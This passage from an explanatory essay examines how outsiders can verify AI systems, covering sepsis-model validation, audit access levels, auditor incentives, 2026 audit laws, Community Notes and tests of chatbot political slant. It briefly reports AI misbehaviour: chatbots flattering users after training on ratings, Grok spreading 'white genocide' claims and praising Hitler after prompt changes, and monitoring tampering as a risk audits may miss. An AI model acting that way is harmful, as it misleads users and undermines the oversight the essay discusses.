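| Short-range forecasts | Months of waiting and hundreds of questions | Yes, as evidence about similar forecasts |
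| Long-range forecast | Years or decades of waiting | Usually too late to help |
| Advice on a personal decision | Knowledge of what would have happened otherwise | No |

AI may make some of this checking faster. If it can routinely turn difficult proofs into Lean code within a day, as it did for Navier–Stokes, fewer proofs will need months of expert reading, although specialists will still have to read the formal statements. But no improvement in AI will make a ten-year forecast resolve sooner, and somebody who leaves a job on an AI system's advice will never learn how staying would have turned out.

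Many medical outputs are hard to check for a different reason. A biopsy can often show whether a suspicious area on a scan is cancer, but doctors cannot justify doing one on every patient whose scan looks clear just to check the AI. They can instead follow a large group of patients and count the cancers the system missed, as the Swedish screening trial did. That gives each patient a good reason to trust the system, but it does not confirm her own result.

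## Having outsiders verify what developers claim

Few hospitals can follow a large group of patients before they buy an AI system, so many start from the developer's figures. Developers earn more if those figures look good, and they choose the test data, decide what counts as a right answer and can withhold disappointing results. In third-party verification, a body that neither built the system nor profits from its sale tests or audits the developer's claims.

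### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Quick treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't be sure that a patient has sepsis until later. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a program that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the program. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's information sheet gave it an "area under the curve" (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5.

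In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the program on 38,455 stays at the university's own hospitals and found an AUC of only 0.63. The program missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552). It raised an alert during 6,971 stays, but only 843 of those involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients for each case they found.

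Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated each case from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The program also used antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, so an alert could count as a success even when a doctor already suspected the condition. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted, which gave them a better ground truth that matched what a hospital wants from a warning. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that they also complained that the growth of commercial models had produced many confidential performance documents that no independent expert had reviewed.

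Results from one hospital may not hold in another. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study in which the program did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested it in a fifth. The table compares the two versions' AUCs. The range for the first version comes from *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction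 Model of Sepsis*.

| Version | Epic's figures | Outsiders' figures |
|---|---|---|
| First (2018) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 at Michigan; 0.47–0.83 across several studies |
| Second (2022) | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 in four health systems; 0.85–0.94 in a fifth, depending on the definition of sepsis |

This time, outsiders broadly confirmed the developer's claim, which is also useful. But they also found things that a hospital could not have learned from Epic's range. When the four health systems set the program to catch 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Catching 60% required a threshold of 14 out of 100 in one system and 37 in another, so a threshold that suits one hospital could be badly wrong elsewhere. In the fifth system, under one definition of sepsis, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors ordered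 a lactate test, which they often order when they suspect sepsis.

The researchers at the four health systems also report that more than 100 organisations still used the first version in August 2025, while 95 used the second. By then the Michigan results had been public for four years, and the second version had been available for almost three. An outside test can't force hospitals to change what they do, even though it gives them a reason to.

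### What an auditor needs to see

The Michigan researchers measured how often the program was right by comparing its scores with patients' records, without needing to look inside it. For checking claims about accuracy, good ground truth is often more useful than the model itself. But outsiders need access to a developer's internal records to learn whether it tested a different version from the one it sells, or ran ten tests and published the best.

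*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for companies whose general-purpose models are at most a year behind the best. Each successive level gives auditors more access and rules out more kinds of error. The paper's cost estimates are rough.

| Level | What auditors can use | Time and cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment; differences between written policy and practice |
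| 2: moderate | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and testing logs; interviews with staff | Months; $1 million or more | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | The whole model, its training data and any company decision, with continuous monitoring | Several years; several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring; collusion between several parties |
| 4: very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

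At the lowest level, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. They might report that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second level, they can repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that it followed its release rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the first level achievable immediately, the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible. Several of them work for organisations that test AI systems and might gain from more auditing, but they openly acknowledge how little a limited audit can show.

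Besides costing money, deeper access increases the risk that someone will leak the model or the company's trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises, under strict confidentiality agreements. Banks and drug companies face the same problem and still let inspectors in, so the need for secrecy can justify controls on access but not a refusal to grant it.

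An audit's scope matters as much as its depth. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, because a company can do harm with a model it uses only internally, and a test of one product would not reveal this. They list four areas of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction. Unreliable answers fall under unintended behaviour. But their example findings concern cyberattacks, release rules and training runs, and even an excellent audit of that kind might not show how often a chatbot is right about drug doses. Somebody has to commission a narrower study with medical specialists and real users to find that out.

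### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Access is of little use to an auditor who has reasons not to report what they find. The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to have private auditors measure their pollution in three seasons of the year. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit a plant for no more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and many paid less than it would have cost to take and analyse the measurements, which suggests that auditors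 were not taking all of them.

The researchers included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose half for a new arrangement:

1. each plant had to accept a randomly chosen auditor;
2. a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of proper measurements and a modest profit;
3. an independent agency repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks;
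4. in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Near the end of the trial, the agencies also repeated measurements at a sample of the other plants. Under the old arrangement, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were only just below it. The new arrangement reduced false reports of this kind by 80%. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from hiring more honest people. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

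Repeating even a fifth of the measurements strongly deters habitual cheating. If an auditor falsifies the results of ten visits, and each visit has an independent 20% chance of being repeated, the probability that at least one gets checked is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The trial can't show how much the repeat measurements contributed, because the researchers introduced all four changes together. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped.

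Duflo and colleagues warn that their results on pollution in Gujarat may not apply even to other kinds of regulation, and AI is very different from pollution. A second agency can measure the same chimney again, but a chatbot may give a different answer each time, and its developer may have replaced the model by then. An AI auditor could still store its questions and marking rules, and a second laboratory could rerun a random fifth of the questions if the developer kept the tested version available. The conflict of interest may be worse in AI, because there are so few frontier developers that an auditor who offends one could lose a large share of its business.

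Brundage and colleagues recommend public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and the companies they audit. They also want an official body to audit the auditors. But they would let companies pay their own auditors at the first two levels, and would require another source of payment only from the third. That requirement seems to start at too high a level, because false reporting was widespread in Gujarat's cheap, routine audits, which most resemble the first level.

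### What to publish, and how often to repeat the audit

An audit that only the developer may read gives the public no new reason for trust. Companies can object that a published list of weaknesses would help attackers. But the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military code should remain safe even if the enemy captures the system, and most computer security experts now take a similar view of software. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) concede in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that secrecy makes an attacker's work harder. Still, a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and a designer who relies on secrecy has less reason to look for it.

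Security researchers have developed a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the developer privately, then publishes it after allowing time for a repair. Some companies also pay outsiders who report flaws. AI auditors could similarly publish their methods and results but delay dangerous details. They would also need to keep their test questions private, since models may be trained on anything public. On the limits of openness, Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that publishing a program's code makes it safer only if people study it.

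They also argue that people need public trust mechanisms for technologies that they don't understand and can't avoid, such as online banking. For example, a browser accepts a bank's website only if a recognised organisation, called a certificate authority, has vouched for it with a certificate. In 2011, intruders used the systems of a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, to create a false certificate for Google. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari now accept a new certificate only with proof that it has been entered in public logs, where website owners can look for certificates they never requested. Customers no longer have to rely on the authority's word alone, even if they don't know the logs exist.

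AI audits could have a public log too. Auditors would register each audit before it began, with its scope and the version under test, so that outsiders would notice if a developer commissioned five audits and published only one. The log would give people better grounds than a certificate on a website for trusting the arrangements that Knowles and Richards want them to trust.

Audits also have to be updated as the system changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose attaching conditions to each finding, such as the model version and the safety filters in use, and treating the finding as expired when a condition no longer holds. A yearly review is frequent enough for a company's decision procedures, but the system's accuracy needs to be retested after every major update and checked automatically in between.

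### Laws and pledges in 2026

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the yearly audits become compulsory only a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers will have to hire the auditor themselves. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, they must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents they publish under the law. The auditor then reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements for its safety framework.

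The audit therefore concerns a company's rules and whether it follows them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the Illinois law, like those of California and New York, covers only frontier models and the most severe harms, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. A developer could pass every such audit even if its chatbot regularly misstated contract law.

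California has concentrated on the auditors. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". The bill's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly makes hiring one optional for developers. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, also calls the framework voluntary and gives 1 January as the law's effective date. Developers have some reason to volunteer, because a company that uses one of these organizations can cite the audit in court if it is sued over harm, and the court may treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive.

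Under SB 813, the company under assessment may pay the auditor at market rates, provided that the payment does not depend on the result. This prohibits the crudest form of bribery, but the company may still have influence over an auditor who hopes for another contract next year, as Gujarat's plants had over theirs. The law allows tests of accuracy, because each organisation proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies, but it doesn't require them. A companion law, AB 1405, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists as passed on the same day, creates a state register of AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that it includes standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. These standards apply to auditors and do not oblige developers to have any particular output checked. California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year unless they set another date.

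The federal government has relied on voluntary promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce it in court. It covers how companies control their own work, so it does not commit them to measuring how often their products give right answers.

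Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed his company to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Assessors inside a company could see decisions as they happen, which Brundage and colleagues expect only at their third level. But Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Whether embedded evaluators give the public good reasons for trust will depend on who chooses and pays them, and on whether they may publish findings that the company dislikes. Like the accord, the pledge arose from worries about dangerous capabilities and the pace of development rather than everyday accuracy.

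Together, these measures could give the public a lot of information about whether companies follow their own safety rules, but none would have required Epic to show that its sepsis warnings were right.

### Whether anyone can vouch for an opaque system

Auditors can report how often an AI system has been right, but in many cases nobody can fully explain how it reaches its answers. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that this opacity breaks the chain of trust on which science depends. Like Hardwig, she starts from the fact that scientists can't check most of their colleagues' work. They therefore have to trust each other, in the demanding sense in which trust can be betrayed, and only people who can answer for what they do can earn that kind of trust.

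Instruments have usually fitted this picture. A biologist who can't explain how her microscope works trusts the engineers who can. But some AI systems are what the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls essentially opaque, meaning that no human, including their developers, could know all the relevant steps, because there are too many and they happen too fast. According to Koskinen, nobody can then take full, informed responsibility for the result, and the chain ends with a machine that can't take responsibility for anything.

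As an example of what may go wrong, she describes a small, brightly coloured patch, designed by researchers, that anyone can print and place in a scene. Image-recognition systems classified almost any picture containing the patch as a toaster, and it was not entirely clear why. Such a system might do very well in ordinary tests, with the flaw unnoticed until somebody thought of the patch.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek offer a different basis for relying on such systems, called computational reliabilism. As Koskinen describes it, scientists may rely on an opaque computation if they can show that it consistently produces reliable results. They can do this by comparing its results with known answers, checking that small changes in the assumptions don't overturn them, looking at its past successes and failures, and drawing on expert knowledge. These tests can be inspected even though the computation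 is opaque. Koskinen agrees that many scientists work this way, but objects that the account justifies only reliance and leaves out responsibility.

Uwe Peters replies to Koskinen that science does not need full transparency. He argues that developers can be responsible for systems whose workings they can't fully follow, and that general conclusions drawn from limited evidence always carry some uncertainty, with or without AI. Koskinen's own paper gives this some support, since she accepts that researchers' thinking is not fully transparent even to themselves. Their colleagues deal with this by asking for records, criticism and repeated experiments, and auditors can ask the same of the people who build and test an AI system.

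The Epic model is also evidence against requiring full understanding. Its first version was a fairly simple formula with fixed weights. Epic kept it secret for commercial reasons, but somebody at the company could have read every weight, and it still performed badly. The second version combines many decision trees and is much harder to follow, yet all four health systems that compared the two against patients' outcomes found that it did better.

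So a person can take responsibility for a limited claim about an opaque system. The researchers who tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model can answer for their claim about its error rate in particular hospitals, under a particular definition of sepsis. If they were careless or lied, they would have betrayed their readers in Koskinen's sense. This accountability is enough to justify trust in the thinner sense, in which an output counts as a reason for belief.

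Koskinen's argument still applies to behavior that such claims don't cover. Nobody can answer for how the system will behave in conditions unlike any that the auditors tried, as the toaster patch shows. A model may also have learned a tendency to miss cases rather than raise false alarms without anyone having chosen that balance. A hospital can accept or reject the balance only if testers think to measure it.

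Computational reliabilism also depends on the testers, because Durán and Formanek require the sources of evidence for a system's reliability to be reliable themselves. Audit reports can fail this requirement, as they did in Gujarat, where 29% of the plant readings were falsely reported as legal.

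## Making the verification credible to groups that distrust each other

An honest, competent audit can give people who distrust the auditor almost no new reason to trust an AI system. Suppose an auditor approves a system that marks school exams. Before the audit, everyone thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is reliable. An honest auditor would approve a reliable system 90% of the time and an unreliable one 10% of the time, but an auditor who takes orders from the government would approve any system. The government's supporters think the auditor is 95% likely to be honest, while its opponents think 20%. If both groups update their beliefs correctly, the approval raises the supporters' confidence in the system from 50% to 86%, but the opponents' only to 54%.

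A more accurate audit would hardly help, because the opponents doubt the auditor's honesty. Even if an honest auditor never made a mistake, the opponents' confidence would rise only to 56%. They may have good reason to doubt, as in the Tuskegee case that Irzik and Kurtulmus discuss. A group that a ministry has deceived before can reasonably ask for more evidence when the same ministry vouches for an AI system.

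### How laypeople can judge an auditor

*Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (Anderson 2011) explains how laypeople can judge scientists by their expertise, honesty, responsibility and consensus. Anderson intends these criteria for anyone with a high-school education and web access. She ranks expertise in eight levels, from laypeople to leaders of the field, and places active researchers in the field well above people with doctorates in other subjects. Her signs of dishonesty include using statistics selectively and misrepresenting opponents. She argues that laypeople should suspend judgement until trustworthy experts agree, then accept the consensus even if a few dissent.

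Responsibility may be the easiest of the four to judge from outside, because it shows in how experts answer their critics. Anderson imagines someone who claims there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils that leads to modern whales, and the sceptic repeats the claim. A layperson who knows nothing about whales can see that the sceptic hasn't answered the palaeontologist. Parents could judge an exam auditor the same way if a teacher published a batch of wrongly marked essays and the auditor merely restated that the system had passed.

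Expertise is harder to judge in AI auditing because the field is too young to have many recognised leaders, and there can be no consensus about a system that only one body has examined. Anderson also expects the relevant information to appear among the first few results of a simple web search, or one prominent link away, because it would be unreasonable to make people search further. An auditor that discloses its funders only in an appendix would fail this test.

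Easy access to good information may still not be enough. Anderson describes experiments by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which groups with different values were willing to defer to experts but disagreed about who the experts were. Participants saw photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate scientists. When a scientist said global warming posed a high risk, 89% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values considered the scientist a trustworthy expert, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the same scientist called the risk low, the figures were 51% and 86%.

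Anderson suggests recruiting spokespeople from many backgrounds, since people tend to believe those who share their values, though she admits that researchers have tested few such remedies. A familiar spokesperson may get people to listen, but one who has only read the auditor's press release adds no evidence, and any trust that follows is no better justified than before. The sceptical group gains a good reason to trust the system only if the people who examined it include someone the group has grounds to believe.

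### Checkers from every camp

In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024), Lukas Finnveden wants as many people and organisations as possible to have a technically capable institution they trust to verify AI. He suggests that bodies with different political affiliations could all check one central system, or that each could train its own truth-seeking AI and see whether the answers agree.

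In the exam example, joint checking could lead both groups to the same conclusion even though they trust different people. Suppose the opponents appoint a second auditor. They think this auditor is 95% likely to be honest, while the government's supporters put the chance at 20%. If this auditor also approves the system, and the two auditors' mistakes are independent, both groups should now be 88% confident.

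The second auditor might instead reject a sound system to embarrass the government. Publishing the test questions and marking rules after the audit would let others check its objections. Finnveden also suggests having a government agency that is non-partisan "in practice and not only in name" review the AI systems that inform official decisions. But people who distrust the government will want evidence that the agency is neutral, so it can't replace checkers from their own side.

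Training separate AIs would give each group more control, but agreement between the AIs could be misleading. Suppose two groups' AIs each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, that falls to 84%, and if they always err on the same questions, it falls to 80%, which is no better than using one AI.

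Correlated errors are likely, since models from rival companies already share many mistakes. Few parties could afford to train a leading model from scratch, so they would probably adapt existing ones. Two parties that adapted the same model would agree on much of what it had learned, true or false. Even separately trained models may have learned from the same websites. People would need to know that the systems differ in their original models, training data and the people who rated their answers before counting agreement between them as strong evidence.

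Agreement between rival groups' AIs is more informative when it goes against a trainer's interests. If a green party's AI finds that nuclear power is safer than the party claims, and an industry group's AI agrees, the green party's influence probably doesn't explain the result. Disagreement is also useful because it shows which answers may depend on who trained the AI. But a party could train a system to repeat its manifesto and call the system truth-seeking. Its members might then trust that system most, which would leave the two camps further apart than before.

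### Agreement between people who usually disagree

The social network X already uses disagreement between its users to decide which fact-checks to publish. In its Community Notes programme, launched in 2021, volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to the public only if raters who normally disagree both find it helpful. The core of the system is a formula that predicts each rating:

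predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall mean, iᵤ is the rater's leniency, iₙ is the note's helpfulness, and fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The last term is positive if rater and note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The program finds the values that best reproduce the ratings, so people who rate alike end up with similar viewpoints without anyone telling the program who is on which side. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful if iₙ is at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if it is −0.08 or lower. Otherwise it needs more ratings.

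In a simplified example, the overall mean is 0.4, all raters are equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-wing raters +1. Two notes each receive 100 ratings:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters who find it helpful | 90 of 90 | 51 of 60 |
| Right-wing raters who find it helpful | 0 of 10 | 34 of 40 |
| Share of all raters | 90% | 85% |
| Note's viewpoint (fₙ) | −0.5 | 0 |
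| Note's helpfulness (iₙ) | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Result | Not shown | Shown |

For note A, the formula gives left-wing raters 0.4 + 0.1 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 and right-wing raters 0.4 + 0.1 + (1 × −0.5) = 0, which are the ratings they gave. Shared viewpoint explains most of the note's popularity, so its helpfulness score is low. Note B has fewer supporters, but viewpoint explains none of its support. The real program also pulls these values towards zero, so a note with few ratings tends to score low even if everybody likes it.

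Outsiders can check the result because X publishes the code and the ratings. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) refitted the model on 212.9 million ratings. In an earlier check on part of the data, its helpfulness scores almost perfectly separated the notes X had published from those it had rejected. A user who distrusts X's management therefore has some reason to believe X follows its own rule. Such checks depend on X continuing to release the data, though. Three weeks after the paper's first snapshot, the public files had shrunk, and the earlier ratings were no longer available.

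### Accuracy, speed and coverage

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study which found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. It also cites estimates that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average, or cut reposts by 46% once a note appears. Miller and colleagues work for SpaceXAI, the company that runs Community Notes, but other researchers produced these figures.

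Coverage is much weaker. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published only 10.85% of the notes in their data. It published 27% of notes about scams, but only about 7% of those about elections or immigration, where people most need a fact-check that both sides accept. Some of the unpublished notes were no doubt wrong or unnecessary. Small language communities also lack raters. Greek notes received a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 overall, and X published 7.8% of them. Adjusting for the number of ratings brought the Greek publication rate close to the global rate.

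The formula also places everyone on a single line, which roughly corresponds to left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second division, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement along the second division, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. The formula records these more divisive notes simply as less helpful, and some of them may be. But it can't show that people at one end of the second division found them helpful. The same could happen if people used this method to assess AI systems, because trust in technology companies may not follow party lines.

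Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes, while people still decide which ones appear. Miller and colleagues report that the number of new notes shown each day has since grown by 86%. In June 2026, SpaceXAI's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown. When it and another writer proposed notes on the same post, it was first 60% of the time. Of the posts with a published note, 42% had only AI notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a further step, "Collaborative Notes", which X introduced in February 2026. X's AI model, Grok, drafts a note and contributors refine it.

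Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI writer on the live platform. Over three months it wrote 1,614 notes, and they compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On the scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. A smaller share of the AI notes was published (13% versus 18%), partly because most human notes had appeared earlier and collected more ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

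These results measure what raters find helpful, which may not be true. SpaceXAI trains its AI writer on past ratings, filters out drafts that raters would probably dislike and deletes notes that get poor early ratings. Thumbs-up ratings encouraged flattery in ChatGPT, and this writer could also learn to please its raters. That is harder when the raters usually disagree with each other, but a note could still pass if it contains a mistake that both sides share. The 97% accuracy figure predates the AI writers, so we can't tell from it whether they have made such notes more common. Andreou and Sirivianos also cite simulations in which small coordinated groups could influence which notes appear.

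### Testing chatbots for political slant

People of different parties may also want to know whether a chatbot treats them alike. Finnveden suggests that independent evaluators compare an AI's answers to questions that are similar except for their political implications. Anthropic published such a test in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair ask for the same kind of help but take opposite political sides. For example, one asks for an essay supporting the Democrats' health policy and the other for an essay supporting the Republicans'. An AI grader judges whether the two answers are equally thorough and engaged. It rated Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%.

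A month earlier, OpenAI had described a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Its grader looked for five faults: stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, inflaming the user's views, dismissing those views, and refusing to answer without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any sign of political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of answers were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean 1% of political answers were biased.

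Both companies used their own models as graders, and AI graders tend to give higher scores to models that resemble them. Anthropic repeated its grading with an OpenAI model and released its test for others to run, which gives outsiders more evidence than a score alone.

In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On average, the respondents perceived a left-wing slant in nearly all the models. This is compatible with high scores for even-handedness, because a chatbot could write equally good essays for both parties on request and still lean one way when somebody asks a plain question about gun control.

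None of these tests can establish where the neutral point is. Users' perceptions depend on their own politics, and a balance between America's two parties may look lopsided in Denmark or India. An even-handed answer can also be inaccurate. Anderson cites an analysis in which nearly 60% of climate articles in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* suggested that the existence or causes of climate change were uncertain, compared with 9% in newspapers in New Zealand and Finland. The American papers presented both sides and misled their readers about the science. A chatbot that did the same could do well on a test of slant, so testers also need to check its answers against the evidence on questions that have a known answer.

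### When the instructions change overnight

A test of slant can also go out of date within hours, because a developer can change a chatbot's answers without retraining it. The developer can edit the system prompt, a set of instructions that begins every conversation and that users normally don't see. In February 2025, users discovered that the system prompt for Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it.

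On 14 May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and the company started publishing the instructions. In July, new instructions told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them, and on 8 July it praised Adolf Hitler in public replies. xAI apologised and attributed the behaviour to a code change that was live for about 16 hours and had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users.

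Authorised changes can affect just as many people. That July, as *The New York Times* reported, Grok's answer to a question about the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day the answer was low birth rates. Whichever answer is better, one company had changed what all Grok's users would get, and an audit from the previous week would no longer have described the system they were using.

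Published instructions help outsiders notice such changes, but people still have to trust that the published version is the one in use. Checkers from several groups could test this by asking the public chatbot the same questions every day and comparing the answers. The Community Notes writer also relies on Grok models, so a change to them could affect many proposed notes at once. But people with different views would still have to approve each note before the public saw it.

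### National origin

Trust in an AI system can also depend on trust in the government that regulates it. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 people in China between February and April 2025. All had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. Participants rated the Chinese model DeepSeek and the American ChatGPT from 1 to 5 on competence and reliability ("cognitive trust"), and on their own willingness to confide in each and expect support from it ("affective trust"). They also rated their trust in the government's handling of AI. The table compares people one standard deviation below and above the average on that last measure.

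| Trust in government | Cognitive: DeepSeek | Cognitive: ChatGPT | Affective: DeepSeek | Affective: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| High | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.25 |

People with little trust in the government considered the two models about equally reliable, while those with more trust preferred DeepSeek, especially as something to confide in. The differences in cognitive trust were small. The sample included many students, and a survey at one point in time can't show that trust in government caused the preference.

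The models' reliability does not depend on what a user thinks of the government, so at least one group's comparison must have been somewhat wrong, unless the two groups used the models for different tasks. Trust in a regulator can be a good reason to trust a system if the regulator tests how often the system's answers are right, but it is a much weaker reason if the regulator mainly checks that the answers are politically acceptable. The survey did not ask participants which of these they thought their government did.

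## How errors come to light after release, and who can act on them

A regulator that tested an AI system in January may know little about it by June. The developer may have updated the model, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-4o more flattering. Even if the model stays the same, new people may start using it, or existing users may use it for different tasks. Suppose a medical system answers 95% of questions about adults correctly but only 70% of those about children. In the trial, 5% of the questions concerned children, so about 6% of the answers were wrong. Children's clinics then adopt the system, and the share of questions about children rises to 40%. Now 15% of the answers are wrong, although the trial report's accuracy figures for adults and children still hold.

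Justified trust therefore needs a way for errors that appear after release to reach somebody who can act on them.

### One odd answer each

Suppose a fault affects one user in 10,000. Among a million users, 100 people would each see one odd answer. Most will blame their own wording or never learn that the answer was wrong. If 2% of the 100 report it, a central body can expect two reports, with a 13% chance of receiving none.

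Faults are less likely to come to light without a central body that collects everybody's complaints. If the same 100 people belong to ten hospital groups of equal size, each with its own complaints desk, the probability that at least one desk receives two or more reports is only about 15%, compared with 60% for a central body. The central body must also recognise that the reports describe the same fault, which is hard when they arrive among thousands of unrelated complaints.

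A single report can be enough to uncover a recurring error if someone can search the system's records for similar answers. Developers can often do this if they have kept the conversations and are legally allowed to search them, but outsiders usually can't.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

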